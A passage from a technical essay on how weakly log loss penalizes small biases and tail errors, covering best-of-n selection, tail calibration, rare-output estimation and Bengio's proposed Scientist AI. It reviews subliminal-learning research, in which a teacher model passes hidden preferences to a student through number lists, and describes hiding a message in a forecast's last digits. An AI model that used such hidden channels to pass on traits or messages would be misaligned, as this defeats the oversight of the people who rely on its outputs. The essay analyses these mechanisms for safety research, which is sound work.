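When λ is small, the same approximation as for predictions that are too sharp or too flat gives an excess loss of about λ²σ²/2. The average score under q is the derivative of ln Z with respect to λ, or about μ + λσ². The tilt therefore moves the average by k = λσ standard deviations, and

excess loss ≈ k²/2

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact for every k.

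| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Share of unbiased answers that the typical biased answer outscores | Excess loss per answer (nats) | Answers until the average evidence reaches 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.125 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.005 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 50.4% | 0.00005 | 60,000 |

No other small distortion shifts the average as far with a smaller increase in log loss. The errors δ(x) sum to zero, so they shift the average by Σ δ(x)(u(x) − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this shift is at most σ√(Σ δ²/p), and for small errors Σ δ²/p is about twice the excess loss. A shift of k standard deviations therefore adds at least about k²/2 nats to the loss.

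Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a similar limit for distortions of any size, provided that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. His limit uses the reverse divergence, D(q||p), which averages over the predictor's answers. Log loss averages over the real answers and has no such limit. Suppose a predictor gives 1% of its probability to answers that score 100 standard deviations above the average, and no real answer scores that high. Its average score rises by one standard deviation, but its excess loss is only 0.010 nats, where a limit like Mroueh's would require at least 0.5. A forecaster could therefore double its estimate of a project's expected cost by adding a small chance of an absurdly high figure, and log loss would hardly penalize the error.

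### Spreading a bias over many answers

If a predictor divides a total shift of K standard deviations equally among N independent answers, each answer shifts by K/N. The total excess loss is

N × ½(K/N)² = K²/(2N)

so spreading the same shift over ten times as many answers cuts its total cost to a tenth.

Suppose shoppers ask a model to choose between two equally good products, and a bias gives one product 1,000 more recommendations than its fair half.

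| Number of answers | Share for the favored product | Excess loss per answer (nats) | Total excess loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.020 | 204 |
| 1 million | 50.1% | 0.000002 | 2 |
| 100 million | 50.001% | 0.0000000002 | 0.02 |

Log loss barely penalizes the bias because it is small compared with ordinary random variation. Among 100 million unbiased answers, the number of recommendations for one product would typically differ from half by about 5,000, so an extra 1,000 is very hard to detect, even though the product still gets 1,000 more recommendations on average.

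A bias of fixed size is much easier to detect in a large sample than in a small one. If a model recommends one of two products 51% of the time instead of 50%, a million answers provide about 200 nats of evidence of the bias. But removing it in training would lower the average loss by only 0.0002 nats per answer.

When answers depend on each other, a bias can add even less to log loss. Suppose the first sentence of an article settles which side the rest will take. If the model raises the probability of one side from 50% to 55% at that point, its loss rises by 0.005 nats on average, and the bias adds no further loss over the other thousand tokens.

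### Choosing the better of two answers

A large bias can also be cheap per token if it applies to a long answer. Imagine a predictor that draws two answers from the true distribution and returns the one it prefers. Assume that the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, and let r(x) be the fraction of answers that rank below x. The predictor returns x if it draws x first and a lower-ranked answer second, or the other way around. Each order contributes p(x)r(x), so

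q(x) = 2r(x)p(x)

The excess loss is the average of ln(p/q), which is −ln(2r), over real answers. Real answers are evenly distributed over the ranks from 0 to 1, and the average of ln r over that range is −1. Therefore

excess loss = −ln 2 − ∫ ln r dr = 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 nats

This is the extra loss for the whole answer. For a 300-token answer, that is 0.001 nats per token, or about a twentieth of a year's progress for OpenAI's pretrained models before 2026. But the answers change considerably. The predictor returns answers from the worst tenth only 1% of the time and from the best tenth 19% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, the average score rises by 0.56 standard deviations.

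A tilt would produce the same rise with an excess loss of 0.159 nats. Choosing the better of two draws adds nearly twice as much loss because it almost eliminates the worst answers, which still occur in the data. If the predictor makes this choice only one time in ten and otherwise returns its first draw, the rise is a tenth as large and the excess loss falls to 0.0017 nats, less than a hundredth of what it was.

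Research on best-of-n selection usually quotes a different number, 0.193 nats. This is the reverse divergence, which averages over the answers the predictor returns:

D(q||p) = ∫ 2r ln(2r) dr = ln 2 − ½ = 0.193 nats

The first figure, 0.307, is how much the loss would fall if training on real answers removed the bias. The second is the average evidence of bias that each of the predictor's answers gives someone who knows the unbiased probabilities. For n draws, Mroueh gives the excess log loss as n − 1 − ln n and the reverse divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

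| Answers drawn | Excess log loss (nats) | Reverse divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

Both formulas overstate the divergence when there are few possible answers. With only two, equally likely answers, choosing the better of two draws raises the preferred answer's probability to 75%, for an excess loss of 0.144 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows numerically that the formula for the reverse divergence is accurate while the number of draws is small compared with the number of possible answers.

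### Biases that cost little

The cheapest biases move probability between outcomes that are already likely, or change a probability by a tiny amount.

| Bias | Example | Excess loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean between plausible answers | Giving one of two equally good answers 52% | 0.0008 per answer |
| Slight overconfidence | Saying 82% when the true probability is 80% | 0.0013 per forecast |
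| Slight underconfidence | Saying 78% when the true probability is 80% | 0.0012 per forecast |
| Framing and word choice | Calling a group "militants" 60% of the time and "rebels" 40%, when real writers are evenly divided | 0.020 per mention |
| Message in the last digits | Replacing the last three of six decimal places | 0.0000003 per forecast |

If the choice between "militants" and "rebels" comes up once in 500 tokens, the bias adds only 0.00004 nats per token to the loss. A reader who sees thousands of such articles could still form a different view of the group.

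The last example assumes a predictor that reports probabilities near 50% to six decimal places. The last three decimal places can encode any of 1,000 messages, or about ten bits. Overwriting them changes the probability by less than 0.001, and the average squared change is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Near 50%, the excess loss is twice the squared change. The message can do harm only if a person or program reads it. Rounding every forecast to three decimal places would remove the message, with about half the excess loss that inserting it causes.

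When several small biases affect unrelated features of an answer, the excess losses they cause add up, so a limit on total excess loss also limits the number of biases, though that number may be large. An excess of 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens allows 4,000 separate biases of 0.1 standard deviations each.

### Information in very small probabilities

Small probabilities can contain a lot of information while barely affecting the loss. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, studied this in distillation, where a small network learns to match the probabilities of a large one. In their example, a large network that recognizes handwritten digits may give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. But if the small network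 swaps the two probabilities for an image, its excess loss on that image is only 0.000007 nats.

To fix this, they raised the temperature of both networks during training, which brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 20, the thousandfold ratio between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ shrinks to about 1.4, and both probabilities become substantial. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only possible digits, swapping the probabilities of 3 and 7 would then add 0.027 nats to the loss, about 4,000 times as much as before.

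The information was useful. The small network made 146 errors on the test images when trained in the ordinary way, and the large one made 67. When the small network also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training data. It still learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. Its general tendency to answer "3" was much too low, but after they raised it, the network recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

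This experiment shows that tiny probabilities can contain useful information, but the researchers had to change the training to make the small network learn it. They also warned that ordinary training hardly constrains the lowest probabilities, so they could be very noisy. When the small network had only 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures worked better than high ones, which suggests that ignoring the smallest probabilities can help. A model's lowest probabilities could reflect a bias that log loss barely penalizes, but they could also reflect random noise.

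### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. The standard experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
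2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies by minimizing log loss. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal, and it often names the cat.

The strength of the effect varies widely across models. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). The probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.0 percentage points on average, but it rose by 9.1 points in one model and fell slightly in another. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models. The student may also pick up a related preference. Zhao and Zhong found in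 *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) that a teacher that favored emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own.

Nief and colleagues thought the effect was an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The add-on's rank limits how complicated its changes can be. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context, with one student naming the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same general instructions as in training and 12.9% of the time without them.

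In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) overturned the conclusion about rank. The best step size for training depends on the rank, and once they tuned it for each rank, the lowest ranks had the strongest effect. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all trained named it 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. They suggest that the preference is a simple way to account for the teacher's numbers. A student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorize the lists instead, but this gets harder with more examples.

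In these results, the student picks up the teacher's preference because the numbers reflect it, so having the preference helps the student predict them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that if the student keeps its original weights, the instruction that minimizes the expected training loss is the one the teacher received. The results are therefore not evidence that training leaves a bias alone when it has little effect on log loss.

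Hu and colleagues also came closest to measuring the divergence. They computed the original model's loss on number lists from teachers that were each instructed to love one of four animals, then averaged the results. The loss was 0.410 nats, apparently per token, with the teacher's instruction and 0.516 with the model's default one. The difference of 0.106 is only an estimate of the KL divergence, and it may be too high, because the teacher never drew its least likely tokens. Part of the gap may also have little to do with animals, because one search method found gibberish instructions that lowered the loss to 0.452 without naming the animal or making the model favor it much more often.

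Even so, 0.106 nats per token is a substantial difference, nearly five times the yearly progress of OpenAI's pretrained models before 2026. Someone who could compare the two sets of probabilities would typically have 20-to-1 evidence after about 30 tokens. People and language models that read the lists can't spot the preference, but Hu and colleagues found it by searching for readable instructions that lowered the log loss. Their method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Subliminal learning shows that a difference between two distributions can carry a trait no reader would recognize, but it doesn't establish that a difference of a thousandth of a nat could.

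### Why the teacher and student usually need the same starting weights

The original theory of subliminal learning applies when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from that starting point by a small change Δ. The student's excess loss on the teacher's data is about ½Δ·FΔ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the predictions respond to each change in the weights. The student's first step of gradient descent is ηFΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The inner product of this step with Δ is

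η Δ·FΔ ≈ 2η × excess loss

which is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step of the same kind, Δ is the direction that strengthens the trait, and the student's step will tend to strengthen it too. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single step, whereas real training takes many. The formula also implies that the first pull toward the teacher is proportional to the excess loss, so a teacher whose numbers are almost normal pulls only weakly.

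If the student starts from different weights, the same change Δ affects it differently. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between an animal and certain numbers is mostly an accident of the weights that the teacher and student share. They tested this by adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. If the link depended on meaning, the noise should have weakened the effect, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

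Shared starting weights help subliminal learning but are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models pretrained with different starting weights, different orders of data, or both. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much it had risen in those cases.

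| What differed between teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise among those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians cover only the runs in which the effect was strongest, so a typical rise between unrelated models would be smaller still.

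Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be very simple. They generated new lists by drawing each number independently at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists. In the smallest models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In a larger family, they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt presumably mattered more there. Context also seemed to matter in earlier work on chat models. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared if the student ignored the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

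### Why a cheap bias may not arise

Defenders of log loss can accept all this arithmetic and reply that a cheap bias isn't a favored one. Suppose something in training rewards a lean at a rate of a nats for each standard deviation. The net benefit of a lean of k is then

ak − k²/2

which is greatest at k = a. If nothing rewards the lean, a is zero and the best lean is zero, however cheap a small one would be. Yanagisawa and colleagues' control group fits this account. Students that learned from the numbers of a teacher with no special preference went through the same training, and their probability of naming the tested animals rose by only 0.03 percentage points on average.

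Training still leaves errors, but they largely cancel if their directions are random. Suppose a predictor's scores are off by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 10,000 answers. The total excess log loss is 50 nats, whatever the directions of the errors. If every error is in the same direction, the total shift is 1,000 standard deviations, but if each is equally likely to be in either direction, the total is typically about 10.

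A random error is also unlikely to concentrate on any particular bias. An excess loss of 0.02 nats allows a shift of 0.2 standard deviations if the whole error lies along one bias. If the error instead points in a random direction among 1,000 independent biases, the typical shift along any one of them is only 0.006 standard deviations, and the chance that the shift along a given one reaches 0.1 is less than 1 in 10⁵⁴. Bengio (2025) makes a similar argument from rarity for his proposed Scientist AI in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he says that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

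This reply's weak point is its assumption that errors are random. Training makes some errors more likely than others, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it favors simple changes that account for many examples at once. Bias can also come from the data. If most writers lean toward one side, the predictor with the lowest log loss reproduces that lean and has no excess loss.

Later training may supply a more direct incentive. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while limiting its divergence from the pretrained version. Mroueh explains that the best solution is an exponential tilt toward the reward. If flattering answers earn slightly more reward, the model will lean slightly toward flattery, the kind of distortion that adds least to the log loss. In the formula above, a reward of only 0.1 nats per standard deviation produces a lean of a tenth of a standard deviation.

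Random errors also cancel only across different questions. A random error is equally likely to favor either of two medicines, but a model's weights are fixed after training, so a million patients who ask the same question would all face the same error. This can happen without any hidden goal or incentive.

A consistent bias can be easier to find as well as more harmful. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to look for a trait that a teacher has passed on through many different data sets. The method averages the changes that the data sets make to a student, assuming that the trait pushes every change the same way while the effects of the individual tasks cancel. A bias that appeared only on a few kinds of question would violate that assumption, and averaging could remove it along with the task effects.

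## Does log loss protect estimates of rare outcomes?

How well log loss protects against forecasts that treat a disaster as nearly impossible depends mostly on whether the data contain disasters of that kind. Log loss has no upper limit, so such a forecast receives a huge penalty if the disaster happens. But the disaster almost never happens, and the forecast receives the huge penalty only when it does.

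Suppose a chemical plant has a one in a million chance of a serious leak on any day, and a forecaster says one in a billion. If a leak occurs, her loss that day is 6.9 nats higher than that of a forecaster who gave the right probability, as with any thousandfold underestimate. But there is a 90% chance that no leak occurs in 100,000 days, in which case her total loss is 0.1 nats lower than the accurate forecaster's.

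The same holds for a model that learns from those records. Each day without a leak favors a slightly lower probability, and if the records contain no leaks, a probability of zero gives the lowest loss. Log loss alone therefore does not protect the estimate of an outcome that is missing from the data. If the model's estimate is still reasonable, it is because the model has generalized from related outcomes, such as small leaks and near misses.

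### Why no proper score can identify a tail

The tail of a distribution covers its extreme values, such as the largest floods or insurance claims. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that no proper scoring rule reliably separates forecasts with the right tail from those with the wrong one. A forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

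Their proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, which means that extreme values become more and more probable under H relative to G the further out they lie. The forecast is

F = (1 − λ)G + λH

where λ is a small positive number. The chance of exceeding a high value x under F, divided by the chance under G, is 1 − λ plus λ times the same ratio for H and G. That last ratio grows without limit as x increases, so F has the wrong tail however small λ is.

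The score hardly changes, though. Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecast A when B is the true distribution. An expected penalty under a mixture is the weighted average of the penalties under its parts, so

(1 − λ) S(F, G) = S(F, F) − λ S(F, H)

Because the score is proper, G can't beat F when F is true, and F can't beat H when H is true. Replacing S(F, F) with S(G, F) and S(F, H) with S(H, H) therefore can only raise the right-hand side. Rearranging gives

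S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

and the right-hand side approaches zero as λ does.

The theorem has three conditions. Forecasters must be free to mix any two permitted forecasts, at least one permitted forecast must have a heavier tail than the truth, and the expected scores in the inequality must be finite. Log loss doesn't need the last condition, because F is at least (1 − λ) times G everywhere. The excess loss is therefore at most −ln(1 − λ), or about λ when λ is small, whatever H is.

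For example, suppose the chance of an insurance claim above x million dollars is e^(−x). A forecaster gives 99.9% weight to this correct distribution and 0.1% to one in which that chance is 1/(1 + x). Her excess log loss is less than 0.001 nats per claim. But she puts the chance of a claim above $20 million at about 1 in 21,000, when it is really 1 in 485 million, and the average claim under her forecast is infinite.

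Brehmer and Strokorb also considered questions whose answer is a single number, such as the largest possible claim. Suppose the answer is $10 million under G and $50 million under H. Under any mixture that includes even a little of H, the right answer is $50 million. A score that rewards the right answer must favor "$10 million" when G is true and "$50 million" when H is true. But the difference between the two answers' expected scores changes in a straight line as the mixture moves from G to H, so the answers must tie at some mixture, even though only "$50 million" is right there. No score can therefore reliably reward an expert for reporting the true worst case. Under mild conditions, it doesn't help to ask for a finite list of other quantities that scores can reliably reward and calculate the worst case from those.

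### Tails that are too light

The forecast in the proof gives extreme values too much probability, but people who worry about disasters usually fear the opposite error. If a forecast gives zero probability to everything beyond some point that the outcome can pass, its expected log loss is infinite. Log loss penalizes a forecast much less when its tail falls too fast but never reaches zero.

Suppose the chance of a claim above x million dollars is 1/x², for x of at least 1. One claim in 1,000 then exceeds $31.6 million. A forecaster has the right distribution up to that point, but beyond it she uses an exponential tail with the right total probability and average. Her excess loss is ln 2 − ½, or 0.193 nats, among claims above $31.6 million, and 0.0002 nats averaged over all claims.

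| Claim size | True chance of a larger claim | Forecast chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $31.6 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $316 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 quadrillion |

If the forecaster's tail goes wrong only at the point that one claim in 10,000 exceeds, her excess loss is a tenth as large.

Log loss penalizes thin-tailed forecasts more when the true tail is even heavier. If the chance of a claim above x million were 1/x, the average claim would be infinite, and so would the expected excess loss of any forecast with an exponential tail. But the average loss on a real set of claims would still look normal until an enormous claim arrived.

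### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns how a forecast behaves in the limit of extreme values, but many practical questions don't involve that limit. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often want a high quantile, such as the claim size that only one claim in 1,000 exceeds, and that under a suitable score the true quantile is the best answer. The same is true of the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold.

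The theorem also does not apply to a finite set of outcomes, where there is no limit to approach. If an event has a true chance of p, a forecast ten times too high has an expected excess log loss of about 6.7p. For a given event, this penalty is a fixed positive number. The same is true for a guardrail that uses only the probability that an action will cause serious harm. But p may be tiny in these cases, which makes the penalty tiny too.

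Language models belong to the finite case, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow an astronomical but finite number of texts. The mixture is still a practical warning, because a model can move 0.1% of its probability over whole texts to any texts at all, and this raises its log loss by at most 0.001 nats per text.

### Checking the tail directly

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once doesn't get around the theorem, even though a forecast that looks good on one score could look bad on another. Suppose that a set of scores caught every forecast with too heavy a tail, so that each such forecast scored worse than the truth by at least ε on some score in the set. By the inequality above, S(G, H) − S(H, H) would then have to be at least ε(1 − λ)/λ on some score, for every λ. As λ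 shrinks, that amount grows without limit.

So the set would give forecast G an unlimited worst penalty if the truth were any H with a heavier tail than G. People could use such a set to distinguish a right tail from a wrong one, but not to rank two wrong forecasts, which is what they mostly use scores for. Allen and colleagues call this "all or nothing".

They propose checking calibration above a high threshold instead. The check has two parts:

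- **Occurrence:** the number of outcomes above the threshold should match the total probability that the forecasts gave to exceeding it.
- **Severity:** when an outcome does exceed the threshold, the size of the excess should match the forecast. If a forecast gives a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 0.2% chance of more than 20 mm, it implies that one in ten of the days above 10 mm will also be above 20 mm.

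A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence and severity conditions both hold more and more closely as the threshold rises. Both are needed, because a forecaster who doubles every probability beyond the threshold passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check. A forecaster who predicts the right number of storms on average but can't tell which days are dangerous may pass the occurrence check and fail the severity check, because the worst storms come on days when she expected mild ones.

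Allen and colleagues applied the check to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical methods for correcting the output of a weather model. One assumed a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavy one. The CRP loss was about 1% better for the logistic forecasts. But above 10 mm and 15 mm of rain, the logistic forecasts failed both parts of the check decisively because their tails were too light.

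The GEV forecasts did much better. At 15 mm, the severity test showed no sign of a problem, with a p-value of 0.83 (the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the forecasts were right). The occurrence test gave a borderline p-value of 0.04. Both methods were fitted by minimizing CRP loss, so the comparison doesn't show which would score better under log loss.

The check also needs data on extreme outcomes. About one observation in 200 exceeded 15 mm, which left roughly 400 to use. For a flood that happens once in 1,000 years, a forecaster would have to assume that the tail continues in the same pattern beyond the largest floods on record. Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, also doesn't require a forecast to be informative, so someone who gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day passes the check.

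### An early test with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to tell whether a language model underestimates rare ones. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by defining an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the sentences it generated as the language, so the model's probabilities were the true ones by definition. The sentence "so what's going to happen?" had a probability of about 1 in 36 million, and a sentence about fisheries in a global financial crisis had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁸.

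They then trained new versions of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network, on a million of these sentences and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others. All the new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. The shortfall also grew faster with sentence length than a constant error per token would explain.

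Training the medium GPT-2 on 30 million sentences instead of 1 million lowered its perplexity on the artificial language from 25.4 to 21.6, a drop in log loss of roughly 0.16 nats per token. But as the training data grew, the underestimation shrank at first and then leveled off. It was also worse in artificial languages that were more predictable.

LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by making up to 30 random edits to the test sentences, such as swapping two tokens or inserting one. This produced 15 million sequences, most of them ungrammatical. The model gave the heavily edited ones too much probability, which fits the view that log loss makes models spread a little probability over nonsense.

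Some of the underestimation was inevitable, because the average shortfall in log probability equals the excess loss, which is positive for any imperfect model. The more informative findings are that the error was larger for rarer sentences and that more data didn't remove it.

LeBrun and colleagues measured an error that log loss directly penalizes, and training removed it for the sentences the models had seen. After about five passes through the training set, the medium GPT-2 gave those sentences almost exactly the right probability, including the rare ones, but it still underestimated the probability of new ones. The findings therefore show that the models failed to generalize, not that log loss is too lenient. The models were also small, with about 110 million parameters in the smallest GPT-2, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

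A model can misjudge rare sentences without misjudging rare events. Millions of different sentences could report a dam failure, and a model might misjudge the probability of nearly all of them but still give dam failures about the right total probability, if its errors canceled out. The experiment didn't measure such totals.

### A loss designed for rare probabilities

Parulekar and Liu designed their score for a different kind of rare probability, the probability that a language model produces a rare output. They want to know the fraction of inputs of a given type for which a particular token is the model's top choice. Unlike an earthquake forecast, which is about the world, this fraction describes the model's own behavior. A model could forecast earthquakes perfectly and still produce a dangerous instruction once in every 100 million prompts.

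Running the model on random inputs is too slow when the answer is around one in a billion, so researchers use indirect estimation methods, and they need a way to score the estimates. Earlier work used a loss with the weight function 1/t², which is infinite when a method returns an estimate of zero, as some methods often do. Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss avoids this by adding a small constant ε. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q,

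loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

The exponent α sets the balance between the two directions of error. With ε = 0, an estimate m times too high has a loss of

p^(2−α) × ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, from u = 1 to u = m

For an estimate m times too low, a change of variable gives the same expression with u^(α−3) in place of u^(−α). The two expressions are equal when −α = α − 3, or α = 1.5, which is why the asymmetry reverses there.

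When probabilities are small, log loss behaves like the case α = 1 because its weight is close to 1/t. Setting α = 2 swaps the penalties for overestimates and underestimates and removes the factor p. A tenfold overestimate then has a loss of 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7, however rare the event is.

With a positive ε, the loss for an estimate of zero is finite. If ε is a hundredth of p, an estimate of zero scores about the same as one a hundred times too low, whether α is 1 or 2. The shift also distorts the other losses, but Parulekar and Liu prove that the distortion stays small if ε is small enough compared with the rarest probability in the test.

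The average over events of different rarity multiplies each loss by p^(α−2), which cancels the factor p^(2−α) and makes the same relative error count about equally for all events. An optional further factor gives the rarest events extra weight. Honest estimates still score best because these factors depend on the true probability and not on the estimate. For the same reason, the averaged loss is useful only on a test set where someone already knows the true probabilities.

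### How the choice of loss changed the ranking

Parulekar and Liu tested estimation methods on three small transformers, using tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Earlier researchers had measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input types.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that trigger the rare token, and often estimated a probability of zero because they found none. The other two used the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. The recombination method splits the activations from many inputs into two parts and re-pairs them as if the parts were independent, and it tends to overestimate. The splitting method, which Parulekar and Liu introduced, moves a population of activations toward the rare output in steps. Each step keeps about 40% of the population,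 so a probability of one in 100 million takes about 20 steps. This method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more and included some drastic underestimates.

The table gives the average SPB loss of the two activation methods. Lower is better, and losses are not comparable across values of α.

| Model | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
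| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the loss treated both directions of error alike, the splitting method did clearly better on two models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted for more, it did worse on all three, because a few drastic underestimates dominated the average. Parulekar and Liu report no results for α = 1. Log loss penalizes overestimates more than either version in the table does, so it would presumably favor the splitting method.

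Some of the "true" probabilities were themselves uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest appearances, the splitting method no longer won consistently at α = 1.5. It still won when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

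The drastic underestimates came from the distribution that the splitting method has to assume for the activations. Parulekar and Liu usually assumed one with heavy tails. On the hardest type of input, they also tested other assumptions on 12 tokens. With normal distributions, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one under the heavy-tailed assumption.

### How much evidence would settle the matter

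With enough observed events, any proper score will reveal a bad estimate of a rare probability. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event its true probability p and another always gives p/2. After n cases, the expected number of events is np. Because both forecasts are constant, their scores depend only on how many events occurred, and the true forecast scores better if that number is above a cutoff. The cutoff is 75% of np for the Brier score, 72% for log loss and 69% for a score with weight 1/t².

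The number of events typically varies by about the square root of np. The next table gives the expected number of events needed for the cutoff to be twice that far from np. The smallest figures are rough.

| Score | Forecast half the true probability | Forecast a tenth of it | Forecast twice it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Log loss | 52 | 11 | 20 |
| Weight 1/t² | 42 | 7 | 27 |

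A score that puts more weight on the tail detects underestimates somewhat sooner and overestimates somewhat later, but it can't make up for a lack of events. If an event has a one in a million chance, it takes about 52 million cases for log loss to distinguish the correct forecast from one half as large.

Even with trillions of tokens of training data, a language model's evidence about rare outcomes is limited by the number of separate events the text describes. Ten thousand articles about one nuclear accident are still evidence of only one accident. A forecaster can sometimes check her estimates by pooling different kinds of event. If she gives a million unrelated events a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, about 100 of them should happen if her estimates are right. Pooling tests only the average, so it could miss estimates that are too low for industrial accidents and too high for earthquakes.

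Tail-weighted scores may be more useful in training, where a model with limited capacity has to trade errors in common cases against errors in rare ones. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned models for tabular data on several proper scores. They found that the choice of score changed the models' performance, but that training on a given score wasn't always the best way to do well on it. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a tail-weighted score will improve estimates of rare events.

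The most direct test would use rare events whose probabilities are known, as LeBrun and colleagues did for sentences. A researcher could write a simulator in which a certain kind of accident has a one-in-a-million chance, train a modern model on the simulator's records by minimizing log loss, and compare the model's estimate with the true probability. Repeating this with different numbers of accidents in the records, including none, would show how much of the model's accuracy comes from the recorded accidents and how much from generalization.

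## Would dangerous bias in a Scientist AI be costly?

Scientist AI is a proposed system whose safety depends on good estimates of rare harms. Its central component is a predictor that has no goals of its own and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The case for its safety is that a dangerous bias would raise the predictor's training loss and would be rare among predictors with the same loss. If the training loss were log loss, many dangerous biases would hardly raise it, so the case would depend mainly on their rarity.

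### How the predictor would work

The predictor takes a statement and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on New Year's Day 2030, and the predictor returns 5%.

The target for these answers is a Bayesian posterior. The prior gives each possible theory of the world a weight that falls exponentially with the length of its description. Bayes' rule then reweights the theories by how well they explain a fixed set of data, and the posterior probability of rain is the weighted average of their predictions. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

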